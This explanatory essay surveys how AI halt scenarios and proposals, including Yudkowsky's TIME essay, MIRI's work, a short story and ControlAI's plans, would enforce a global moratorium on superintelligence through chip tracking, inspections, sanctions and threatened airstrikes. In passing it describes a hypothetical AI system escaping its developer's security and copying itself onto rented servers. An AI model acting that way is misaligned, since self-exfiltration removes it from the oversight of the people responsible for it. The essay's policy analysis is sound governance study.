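# How AI Halt Scenarios Depict Enforcing a Global Moratorium

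## What halt scenarios are and what enforcing a halt involves

A halt scenario is an account of the future in which the world has to stop developing more capable general-purpose AI, for years or decades, because nobody will learn to make it safe in time. Since 2023, writers have produced such accounts as essays, stories, draft treaties and long narrated forecasts. They are about superintelligence (ASI), which is AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Several companies are trying to build it, and these writers expect them to succeed before researchers solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. The writers also expect a misaligned superintelligence to escape human control permanently, and probably to cause human extinction, whichever country or company built it.

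Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, state this premise most starkly in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If any group builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, they write, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in The Decoder). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), written by some of their colleagues, makes a weaker claim, that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt. Under either claim the halt has to cover everyone, and MIRI's *Summary* of its AI governance research accordingly describes a stable moratorium as lasting, global and enforceable.

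Accounts differ on how the world arrives at a halt. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes several short scenarios. In one, an AI system breaks out of its developer's security and copies itself onto rented servers, and governments take this as a warning of worse to come. The states in these scenarios agree to shrink new training runs or stop them altogether, and each then needs a way to check that the others are complying.

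That last step is the hardest. Most treaties survive some cheating. A factory that keeps making a banned ozone-depleting gas does damage in proportion to its output, and the ozone layer can still recover if other countries comply. The premise of a halt, however, is that a single project could undo everyone else's compliance, whether it goes undetected or everybody detects it and nobody stops it. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcement elsewhere, they estimated that the pause would last until the next closest developer caught up, likely in a couple of years.

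*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that, under certain conditions, a state's own interest favors a moratorium. It is responding to critics who say that each state has a reason to defect even if all would be better off stopping together. Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on their book's website, where they argue that a government that understood the threat would no more want to build a superintelligence than to kill its own citizens. They suggest that people who expect defection are picturing a leader who sees a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone.

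How much enforcement a halt needs therefore depends a good deal on what leaders believe, and the two MIRI arguments have different implications here. A 10 percent risk may be ample reason to sign a treaty, but it is close to the odds at which, according to the book, a reckless leader might gamble. If leaders believe the risk is lower, a halt must rely more on inspectors and sanctions. Shared fear would not be enough either, because governments cannot know what other governments believe. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips.

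### Why enforcement starts with chips

The plans for enforcing a halt depend on the fact that nobody can yet build frontier AI on a laptop, because enforcement would be close to hopeless if anyone could.

A modern AI model consists largely of hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers called weights. In a training run, computers feed the model enormous amounts of data, repeatedly measuring how far its output falls short and adjusting the weights slightly. Developers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The finished weights are a file that its owner can copy and run on far fewer chips than the training needed, so halt plans aim to stop a dangerous model before anyone trains it.

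The largest known run, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to mid-2026 figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. The usual yardstick for AI hardware is Nvidia's H100, a specialized processor that performs about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. A single H100 running flat out would need some 16,000 years to do what Grok 4's training did. Developers therefore wire thousands of chips together and split the work among them. As Rahman, in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*, records, a leading run used 800 processors in 2016, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used 16,384 H100s in 2024. OpenAI had by then trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

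A developer can use fewer chips by training for longer, but only up to a point. Epoch AI finds economic reasons to keep a training run under about nine months. With chips running at half their peak speed, a run the size of Grok 4's would need roughly 43,000 H100s to finish in that time. The nine-month figure applies to a fast-moving industry, though, and a secret project during a halt, with no rivals about to overtake it, might accept a run of several years on fewer chips.

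Very few firms can make this hardware. Nvidia's chips supply over 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of all advanced chip fabrication at about 90 percent. TSMC also essentially controls the packaging step that joins processor to memory. Epoch AI lists SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron as the makers of that memory. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, according to Reuters' *ASML Keeps Lock on EUV Lithography for AI Chip Boom* (2026).

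A coalition that included the governments of these few countries could monitor or cut off nearly all new supply. MIRI therefore calls controlling chips a very promising approach, but says it would become much less promising if the supply chain spread before anyone acted. China's Huawei already provides a small but growing share of the world's capacity.

### The four tasks

Controlling the factories does not affect chips already sold, so the first task is to find them. Stanford HAI counts 17.1 million H100-equivalents (units of computing capacity equal to one H100 chip) worldwide at the end of 2025, with the total having grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Much of this capacity is easy to locate. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71 percent of it, and the largest known data center draws about 1.1 gigawatts, which is hard to hide.

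The remainder is still about five million H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the absolute number of chips outside monitoring, whatever their share of the total. If a chip registry, the record of where chips are and who holds them, covered 99 percent of the world's capacity, it would still miss 171,000 H100-equivalents. At half of peak speed, those could repeat the largest known training run in about ten weeks, if someone managed to gather, connect and power them. The missing chips might instead be scattered among thousands of owners who have no such plans, and an inspector could not tell which is the case from the registry alone.

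Once inspectors know where the chips are, they must check what the chips are being used for. Knowing their location is little help, because the chips that train new models also run existing ones for customers. Most halt plans would allow this second use, called inference. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month, or about 70 in the time the original took. One seventieth of a declared, mapped and otherwise lawful data center of this size would therefore be enough to train another GPT-4 in that time. Scher and colleagues want devices on the chips to eventually report how they are used, but expect inspectors to need continuing physical access at first. Remote methods are immature, and an owner could defeat some of them by declining to update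 the chips' software.

The third task is to restrain research, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation required to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for five years into a halt, a project could match GPT-4 with about 100 of the same chips, where OpenAI used 25,000. After a few more years, the hardware needed would be in people's homes. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor it there, and they think it would be wrong to try.

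Research has no supply chain and uses little electricity, so *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) treats it as a separate verification problem. It defines verification broadly, as any method that makes one party justifiably more confident that another is following the rules. In practice this means monitoring people, through interviews, intelligence work and protection for whistleblowers, as Scher and colleagues propose. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Of the four tasks, this is the least physical and probably the one where a clean inspection is the weakest evidence of compliance.

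These measures only provide information, and someone must then respond to either a holdout or a violator. A holdout is a state that never joins the agreement, so it has not accepted inspectors or broken a promise. A violator joins and then breaks the rules, either openly or through a covert project, meaning a secret effort to build prohibited AI with undeclared chips. Export controls are aimed mainly at holdouts, while inspections are aimed at secret violators. Inspections don't help against a state that cheats openly, and the remaining tools range from diplomacy and sanctions to sabotage and war. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, and the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies still says that military force may be necessary.

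Whether any response arrives in time depends on breakout time, which is how long a state that abandons the agreement would need to build the prohibited AI. Most plans let existing chips keep running existing models, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge the worry that this leaves breakout time too short. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might extend it to a decade or more, but would require a much greater sacrifice.

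Breakout time can also shrink while everyone complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Chips accumulate during the pause while permitted capability stays fixed, so a secret project that starts later reaches the frozen frontier faster. In Gan's worked example, the follower would need 12 months to reach it if it started at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it started two years in. After month 18.9, the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs more than cooperation is worth to at least one of the two countries. Halving the cost of monitoring moves that date to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out the agreement from the first day. The inputs are assumptions, so the direction of these results is more reliable than the dates. By the same logic, breakout time would stop shrinking if the halt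 also stopped chip production.

### Scenario scrutiny

A plan can name all four tasks and still not work. In October 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 forecast *AI 2027*, proposed a test for this in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. The test is to write a plausible, detailed story in which the policy makes the world better, and an author who cannot do so should take that as a serious warning. The author mostly asks what happens next, and then whether "the world is in equilibrium", meaning that every actor in the story has already done whatever best serves its interests. The group's example of a failure is an international AI agreement whose author forgets that its members are probably looking for ways out.

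Scenario scrutiny also exposed a gap in the work of AI Futures Project, which invented the test. In a draft of its scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China agreed to a pause before either had an AI that could outdo human programmers. The group then noticed that a robust agreement would need verification technology, much of which did not exist yet, so it added an earlier crash program to develop it. A list of policy principles could have hidden this gap indefinitely. In the finished scenario, released in July 2026, states back a slowdown by threatening to destroy each other's chips. AI Futures Project suspects that scenario scrutiny is rare because people who apply it to their favorite policies may not like what they find.

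One reader commented on the original post that real leaders act on ego and whim, so reasoning from incentives misleads. AI Futures Project replied that it counts against a plan if it works only when a major actor defies its incentives, though an author may still argue that the actor will. Another reader thought the method stops too early, because every scenario tacitly assumes who may decide and who will comply without enforcement. That objection seems right, and it matters more for a halt than for most policies. Passing the test is also a low bar, and the author decides whether inspectors in the story find the hidden data center. AI Futures Project compares passing to submitting the blueprint required with a builder's bid, which does not by itself win the contract, and warns that a vivid story can make its own author overconfident.

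To understand how each account handles enforcement, it helps to follow a single breach from beginning to end. The main questions are who detects the breach and with what access, who decides that the evidence is good enough to act on, whether the accused state can block that decision, and what the other states do next. Some authors answer these questions only in the abstract and never show a state cheating, so the arrangements they describe are never tested. Others do show a breach, but it also matters whether they ask if the response would work, for example whether the bombs would reach the chips or the sanctions would hurt before the training run finished.

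## Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME essay and the airstrike on a rogue data center

In late March 2023, an open letter called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought it asked for far too little. His reply, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, appeared in TIME on March 29. He guessed that making superhuman AI safe could take thirty years or more, and he wanted an indefinite worldwide stop. He recalled in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that the magazine had given him one day to write the piece, which may explain why nearly all of his enforcement program fits into one paragraph.

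### The program

Under Yudkowsky's proposal, governments shut down all large training runs and all large GPU clusters, the computer farms used to train the most powerful models. They cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, and lower the cap over the years as training algorithms become more efficient. Governments and militaries are not exempt. Yudkowsky would have liked to exempt AI trained only for biology, but he would drop that exception at once if it complicated matters. Countries immediately make multinational agreements to keep the banned work from moving abroad, and all GPU sales are tracked. If a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster, members should fear a shooting war less than a violation of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

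The proposal's diplomacy depends on its refusal to exempt militaries. Yudkowsky wrote that if the United States moved first, China would need to see that the United States was trying to prevent a danger to everyone, not seeking an advantage. Chinese leaders would not believe that if the Pentagon kept a computing cluster running.

Yudkowsky would lower the cap over time to compensate for better algorithms. He proposes no limits on research itself, so the cap would have to fall as fast as algorithms improve. If it started at the size of GPT-4's training run and fell by two-thirds a year, to match the algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues assume, then after ten years it would equal roughly 40 days' work for a single A100 chip. Progress would probably slow once the big clusters were shut down, since researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Even so, inspectors would eventually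 have to look for small clusters as well as giant ones, and Yudkowsky does not describe how they would do it.

Shutting down a cluster also leaves its chips in the racks. In 2023 Yudkowsky did not say whether the owners would have to seal them, hand them over or scrap them, and breakout time depends heavily on which they do. By 2026 he had outlined an answer in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, proposing a law under which states would collect the specialized chips in a limited number of data centers and allow their use only under international supervision. He left the details to MIRI's draft treaty.

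### From suspicion to strike

The airstrike would target a country that refuses to join the moratorium, extending an agreement among some countries into a worldwide ban. Yudkowsky explained the reasoning in an addendum to the TIME essay on March 31, 2023. He wrote that a plan requiring every country to sign voluntarily would be impossible, but that a coalition of nuclear-armed states willing to strike outsiders might save itself even if Russia refused to join.

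Yudkowsky wrote very little about how the airstrike would happen, although much depends on it. His only word on detection is "intelligence." Spies would have to tell a prohibited cluster from an ordinary data center, and he doesn't specify how large a cluster must be to be prohibited. The coalition would act during construction, before the holdout had trained anything. Acting this early makes sense because a finished model is easy to copy, but the coalition would be bombing a building because of what it believed the building was for. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist, even though they had years of inspections to draw on.

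Yudkowsky did not say who would decide to order a strike. His addenda refer to "allied countries" and "a coalition of nuclear countries," but they don't describe a council or voting rule, or specify whether one member may act alone. The obvious existing body is the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France each hold a veto. Russia could therefore block any resolution authorizing a strike on its own territory. A coalition that went ahead anyway would have to claim self-defense against a country that had not attacked anyone.

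The program also includes no step between tracking chips and airstrikes. Yudkowsky mentioned sanctions in an addendum of March 30, but as an example of the suffering that an effective treaty may cause, and he did not say that members would try them first. The program does not address members that break the treaty, though they would be the easier case legally because they would have accepted its rules.

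The essay also does not describe what would happen after the airstrike. Yudkowsky argues that members should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange, but he does not say whether they would respond to a retaliatory attack, who would defend the country that sent the aircraft, or whether they would bomb again if the holdout rebuilt.

### The charge of accepting nuclear war

Press coverage focused on the essay's last lines. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* said that Yudkowsky wanted the world to threaten to nuke countries that would not stop their research. He denied this in the March 31 addendum. He wrote that the coalition would use conventional weapons, and that the nuclear risk he meant was retaliation by the other side. He supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first and saw no reason to give it up.

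The text supports him on this, but VICE's headline is more accurate than its account of the threat. Yudkowsky asked states to declare publicly that they ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. Anyone who accepts that ranking prefers nuclear war to an uncontrolled superintelligence if those are the only two possible outcomes.

VICE also argued that the United States and China were the countries most likely to bomb each other's data centers, and that either would treat such a strike as the start of a war. The Pentagon had recently shot down a Chinese balloon and could not be expected to tolerate an air raid on San Antonio. VICE is surely right about the consequences, but Yudkowsky described a case in which both powers belong to the coalition. The objection does show how much his plan depends on both of them joining. If the United States stayed out, the holdout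 would be a nuclear superpower whose companies own most of the world's AI chips, and the plan includes no response to that situation other than an airstrike.

### Deterring Russia

In Yudkowsky's own test case, Britain, the United States and China come to believe that large training runs might wipe out humanity, but Russia starts building a big cluster anyway and credibly promises to answer any conventional attack with nuclear weapons. If Russia expects the allies to back down, but they feel they have to strike, the two sides will blunder into a nuclear war. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the allies to make very clear, well in advance, what they believed and what they would do. He added that this advice would hold even if the allies were wrong and the cluster was harmless.

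This argument for candor is hard to fault, but it addresses only wars that start from misunderstanding. Russia might understand the threat and build anyway because it expected the coalition to split. One of Yudkowsky's own examples, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, illustrates the difficulty. He cited a view that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he mistook the diplomatic politeness of Britain's warnings for softness. But Britain had publicly guaranteed Poland's independence in March 1939. Hitler seems to have misjudged Britain's resolve at least as much as its wording, and plainer language might not have corrected that.

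Critics who called the plan brinkmanship imagined the roles reversed. If China ordered the United States to close OpenAI within six months or face strikes on Silicon Valley, they argued, the US government would almost certainly refuse, because it would suspect a bluff and expect any concession to invite another demand. It might well speed up its AI work and move it somewhere harder to hit.

Unlike China in this example, Yudkowsky's coalition would already have closed its own clusters, including the military ones, at enormous expense. Governments rarely give up that much to support a bluff, so the sacrifice would be better evidence of fear than any declaration. But Russia would have to be able to see that the clusters were closed. If it suspected that the Americans had kept a secret one, the ultimatum would look like an attempt to disarm a rival, and Russia would have more reason to resist.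 The 2023 program has no inspectors who could check, so the gap in verification also weakens the deterrent.

Whether the coalition ought to carry out its threat against Russia is a separate matter, and a little arithmetic helps. Let *p* be the chance that the Russian data center, if left alone, leads to extinction. Let *q* be the chance that a strike on it brings a nuclear exchange, and let *d* be the harm of that exchange as a fraction of the harm of extinction. If the strike removes the danger completely, it is worth the risk only when

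*p* > *q* × *d*.

Yudkowsky stipulated that Russian retaliation was certain, so *q* is 1. For someone who thinks a nuclear exchange would be a tenth as bad as extinction, the strike is justified only if the data center has more than a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. If Russia could rebuild and the strike removed only half the danger, that threshold would rise to 20 percent. The threshold would be far lower for someone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent.

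Yudkowsky thinks *p* is close to 1, which is above any of these thresholds. However, he wrote that the allies would refuse to let Russia proceed if they believed large runs carried "some risk" of annihilation, even knowing that Russia would retaliate. But "some risk" is not necessarily enough to justify a strike. Scher and colleagues consider a 10 percent risk enough to justify a halt, and a government that agreed with them might gladly sign the treaty and still be right to hesitate over this strike.

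In 2026 Yudkowsky considered an easier case. North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data center. Diplomats tell North Korea that it is terrifying the United States and China, and that the data center will be destroyed with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down. If North Korea still refuses, the strike goes ahead. Yudkowsky doubts that it would respond with nuclear weapons, since it probably knows how badly that would end. If the chance of nuclear retaliation were 5 percent, and a nuclear exchange again counted as a tenth as bad as extinction, the threshold for striking would fall to half a percent.

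This version at least includes a warning before the attack. It also sets a small, poor state against its main enemy and its main trading partner at once. Russia has thousands of warheads, and no outside power has comparable leverage over it. The confidence that seems reasonable about North Korea does not extend to Russia, so the harder of his two examples still depends on the ranking of catastrophes he gave in 2023.

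A nuclear-armed holdout could also put its chips where a strike would threaten its leaders. In a debate published in April 2026, the software engineer John Alioto asked what the coalition would do about a data center underneath the Kremlin. The Russians could not tell missiles aimed at it from an attempt to kill their leaders, and they could not be sure the warheads were conventional until they landed. A government that had read the coalition's warnings would have good reason to choose such a site. Announcing the strike in advance reduces the danger of miscalculation before construction starts, but may increase it once the aircraft are in the air.

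### Force by states and violence by individuals

Alioto was debating Liron Shapira in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* (2026), a debate prompted by an attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on April 10, 2026. Police arrested a 20-year-old man on suspicion of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the gate, according to Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026). The man had a manifesto warning that AI would cause human extinction, and some people online blamed "AI doomers" for the attack. PauseAI, in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), condemned all violence and confirmed that the suspect had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier. Three days after the attack, Yudkowsky published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*.

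Yudkowsky had distinguished lawful from unlawful force in 2023, when he wrote that an honest advocate of any law should admit that it is backed by guns. In the 2026 essay, he explained that lawful force is different because it comes from a short list of known sources and people can avoid it by learning and following the rules. For example, a taxpayer who pays does not get shot. An attack on an executive's house has neither feature, and other people cannot know who will be next.

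He also argued that such attacks could not work, even setting aside moral objections. Every leading company wants more chips than Nvidia can sell, so if one company collapsed, its rivals would buy its share. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to close it, Google would appoint a new one. In his view, stopping 5 percent of AI research would only delay everyone's death slightly, rather than save 5 percent of the people.

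The same reasoning limits the case for an airstrike. Yudkowsky accepts that destroying one data center achieves nothing while the others keep running, no matter who does it. He says he was always talking about states protecting a ban that already worked. He complains that opponents misquote him as calling for "bombing datacenters." An airstrike is a kind of bombing, but the phrase leaves out the condition that a working ban already exists, without which his argument gives no state a reason to strike.

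Shapira, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at around 50 percent, defended the TIME line as a normal feature of any strictly enforced treaty. He said it is misleading to call a whole policy violent because it would lead to an airstrike if somebody broke the treaty. Alioto replied that Shapira was misstating Yudkowsky's position, and that the essay made no exception for countries that had never signed. Alioto is right about the text, because the 2023 sentence is about a country outside the treaty and Shapira's defense covers only those that violate it. Shapira's claim that treaties normally work this way is also a stretch, since most rely on sanctions, lost benefits or the threat that other members will stop complying.

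Yudkowsky had already conceded part of this in the March 31 addendum, where he agreed that most international agreements bind only their signatories and that a declared intention to strike an outsider would be "extraordinary." He cited Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. The comparison is weak because Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

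Yudkowsky uses the word "lawful" in an unusual sense when he applies it to a strike on a holdout. A strike announced years in advance, under a published rule, would be predictable and avoidable, but it would not depend on the target country's consent, and an empire's ultimatum can be predictable and avoidable too. One reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that states reliably provide it, since many of them use force capriciously. That is a serious worry for a coalition with no agreed procedure for judging evidence, because a holdout can avoid the strike only if it knows what counts as a prohibited cluster and trusts the coalition to recognize an innocent one.

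### "AI Eyes"

Oliver Ridge, a newcomer to the forum LessWrong, turned these proposals into a very short story. He probably wrote it in 2023 or 2024, since he credits Yudkowsky's ideas and the calls for a global moratorium, and seems to be guessing when GPT-5 would come out. The story is a transcript of a Canadian radio special broadcast on November 30, 2032, ten years to the day after ChatGPT's release. The first guest, General Liam Scott, is there to explain the Canadian military's part in a program called AI Eyes.

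The announcer asks the general for background. He says that after GPT-5 was released in 2025, the UN created AI Eyes to enforce a ban on very large training runs. The program controls shipments of high-end computer parts. It also has "military strike capabilities in order to shut down regimes that flaunt our orders," and he gives North Korea as an example. Since 2026 it has been lowering the permitted size of models. The announcer then asks about Canada, whose scientists work on AI safety and whose forces help monitor GPU sales.

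Nearly every clause has a counterpart in the TIME paragraph, from the falling limit to the tracking of chips. Ridge's main change is to name the enforcers and have them work for the UN. A UN program sounds more legitimate than an alliance of nuclear powers, but it is subject to Security Council vetoes, and the general does not explain why China and Russia approved a body that gives orders to governments and can attack them. They must have agreed quickly, because the limits were already falling the year after GPT-5 appeared. The real GPT-5 came out in 2025, and no such program followed.

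The remark about North Korea is the only sign of a breach. AI Eyes may have already struck North Korea, or the general may only be naming a country that it could strike. If there was an attack, a radio audience in 2032 would surely remember whether North Korea used its nuclear weapons. If there was none, something persuaded North Korea to give way, and explaining what did so would have been the most useful thing the general could have told anyone. His wording also goes further than Yudkowsky's. Destroying a data center is a limited act that a government can survive, but a government that expects foreigners to shut down the regime has little to lose by retaliating.

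Ridge called the story a work in progress, and a page of dialogue need not have the detail of a treaty. But the form he chose makes enforcement look easier than it would be. The speaker is a general on the enforcing side, interviewed seven years after the program began on a friendly morning show that could air only if the halt had held. Someone scrutinizing the scenario would ask the general how AI Eyes learned about the North Korean chips, who gave the order, and what happened the next day.

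## ControlAI's A Narrow Path and the 2026 push for a legal ban

Yudkowsky's 2023 program went straight from tracking chips to bombing data centers. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, focuses mostly on measures between those two, such as licenses, inspectors, treaties and sanctions. Its main plan is *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti, who founded and runs ControlAI, with Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport. They propose measures to prevent anyone from building a superintelligence for at least 20 years and leave the world stable. They want states to agree on these measures because they think it would be dangerous for one country to impose them.

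### Three phases and a set of limits

In Phase 0, called Safety, countries immediately adopt laws and create institutions that should keep anyone from building a superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1, Stability, adds international institutions so that the limits survive rivalry between states and rogue projects. In Phase 2, Flourishing, researchers develop a science of intelligence that lets them build powerful AI and keep it under human control. A Narrow Path addresses rivalry between states only in Phase 1, although one capable country without such laws could defeat Phase 0.

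Miotti explained the 20-year figure in a late 2024 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He called it a "forcing function" because planners have to check whether their measures would last that long, when they might otherwise settle for ones that help a little. He expected superintelligence within 3 to 15 years. He thought governments might build the necessary institutions in under 20 years, but he did not want to bet on it.

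Some of the limits apply to AI systems of any size. Developers may not build AI that improves other AI, AI that can break out of the environment it runs in, or AI whose dangerous abilities they cannot rule out in advance. The first rule protects all the others, since a system that improves itself could soon outgrow any limit, but compliance with it is hard to check. Miotti would forbid OpenAI to have GPT-4 contribute considerably to GPT-5 but would let it use AI to transcribe a meeting, and he leaves the cases in between to the courts. He acknowledged that OpenAI and Anthropic were already using their models to speed up their engineers. An inspector would have to judge how much a model had contributed to its successor, which can't be determined by counting chips.

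*A Narrow Path* also proposes licensing large training runs and capping the total computing power of any single data center. Inspectors could then calculate breakout time in advance, because a violator would have to smuggle in more chips and still train for years. When the interviewer asked about a developer who splits one run among a hundred sites, Miotti replied that slow connections make this inefficient and that good monitoring would catch it.

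ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a separate brief for national governments, proposes a licensing system based on compute thresholds. A developer would need a license to train a model using more than 10^25 FLOP, and a data center or cloud provider would need one to operate more than 10^17 FLOP per second. The regulator could revoke licenses, delete AI systems and pursue criminal charges. *Taking control* (2023), an earlier and stricter proposal, would have a multinational institution enforce a worldwide prohibition above 10^24 FLOP.

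The training threshold is a fiftieth of the compute used to train Grok 4, and the data center threshold is only about 100 H100s. Running at half of peak speed, an unlicensed site just below that size would need more than six years to complete a 10^25 FLOP run. But after three years of algorithmic progress at the rate Scher and colleagues assume, the same site could produce an equally capable model in about 12 weeks. Miotti's remedy is to treat any AI that outperforms human remote workers as if it had crossed the compute threshold. That would work if a developer submitted its models for testing, but a covert project would not.

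### A state that refuses or cheats

Phase 1 has two main international bodies. The International AI Safety Commission, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would monitor stocks of computing power and check that countries enforce the rules. The Global Unit for AI Research and Development, or GUARD, would be a joint laboratory, secured the way governments protect military secrets and allowed to do more advanced work than private companies. It would share what it proved safe with signatory countries.

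GUARD is the plan's main incentive for countries to join. The interviewer asked why a country like Nigeria should sign if it might grow faster by staying out. Miotti answered that Nigeria would be as exposed to extinction as everyone else, and that it would receive GUARD's technology. But he conceded that a powerful tool for biology could help someone design a pathogen, so GUARD might have to release some results only to governments or through specialized channels. GUARD would probably have to restrict its most valuable inventions the most, which makes the offer less attractive to a state that expects to develop them itself.

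For states that are not persuaded to join, Miotti said that members should "monitor and sanction countries that do not follow the system." In that answer he did not specify the sanctions, who would decide to impose them, or what members would do if they failed. He said the alternative to cooperation is war, which between nuclear powers means nuclear war, so states should try cooperation first. Miotti says less than Yudkowsky about how a strike on a holdout would go, because he treats it as what happens if there is no agreement, while Yudkowsky treats it as part of the agreement.

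Miotti cited the IAEA, the Biological Weapons Convention and the worldwide rejection of human cloning as evidence that cooperation can work. The convention is an awkward example, because the Soviet Union joined it in the 1970s and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in history. Miotti acknowledged that states sometimes defect, but pointed out that they have rarely used such weapons. That reassurance does not extend to superintelligence, because by his own premise a secretly built one would be catastrophic even if nobody chose to use it.

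### Why ControlAI opposes a ban in one country

By 2026, some American politicians wanted to stop data center construction at home without waiting for a treaty. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt new data centers until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour set out ControlAI's case against this kind of ban. They argue that companies would keep using their existing data centers, build new ones in places like the United Arab Emirates, or spend the money on better algorithms. They cite an estimate that training a model equivalent to GPT-2 once cost about $43,000 and now costs $73. They also argue that Chinese companies, including Alibaba, would carry on.

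ControlAI distinguishes superintelligence from its "precursors," such as chips and today's models. It argues that a country should ban superintelligence even if no other country does, because an uncontrollable system threatens that country's own government first. But giving up precursors when other countries keep them would be unilateral disarmament, since armies, scientists and businesses all depend on them. ControlAI therefore wants agreements on precursors that take effect only once a critical mass of countries has joined.

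Sanders's bill relied partly on trust, but it would also have barred exports of advanced chips to countries without laws against the dangers of AI, according to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data...*. That would give other governments a reason to follow, though a weaker one for China, which is learning to make its own chips. ControlAI's approach solves the problem of who goes first, but it adds delay. A critical mass of countries would have to include both the United States and China, so either could hold up the start indefinitely while algorithms improved.

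Leahy and Alfour are more specific than Miotti was in 2024 about what members would do to a country that broke the rules. Members would impose export controls if it built data centers above a certain size, and sanctions, tariffs or embargoes if it automated too much of its economy or put general-purpose AI into its military command systems. Other countries would have a "legitimate right to self-defense" against one pursuing superintelligence. Leahy and Alfour do not say how much automation is too much, or who would judge that a country was pursuing superintelligence. They do say that OpenAI and Meta have announced they are building it, so another government could already invoke this right against the United States if it held Washington responsible for American companies.

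### The claim that no state has an interest

In June, Miotti (2026) proposed a gentler version in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. Each member would prevent its own companies from building superintelligence, and if a non-member tried to build it, members could respond with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. Miotti did not mention force, whereas MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would deny non-members AI chips altogether and has an article on "Protective Actions."

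Miotti can ask for less because he thinks no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, building something that could overpower every government's security forces and might wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares make much the same argument. If it is correct, a treaty against superintelligence differs from most arms control, where each side wants to keep the weapon while the other gives it up. Governments would police their own companies without being told to, and inspectors would mostly reassure states that had no wish to cheat. Any government that held out would have misunderstood the danger, so briefing it might do more good than an embargo. The remaining hard cases would be companies, criminals and terrorists, whom governments are used to controlling.

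The argument covers only the finished superintelligence. Leahy and Alfour insist that its precursors are a source of military and economic strength, so states have every reason to want more of them. A government could sincerely hope that nobody builds a superintelligence and still want to get closer to one than its rivals. That would be manageable if everyone knew where the limit was, but Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that nobody can yet measure intelligence well enough to set one, which is why the plan uses computing power as a stand-in. Treaty members would be tempted to approach a limit that none of them could identify, and their shared fear of superintelligence would not settle disputes about how close was too close.

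### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On September 3, 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill that combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on advanced AI development. That day, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the full text was not yet out and it was unclear how much support the bill would get. The bill has not become law.

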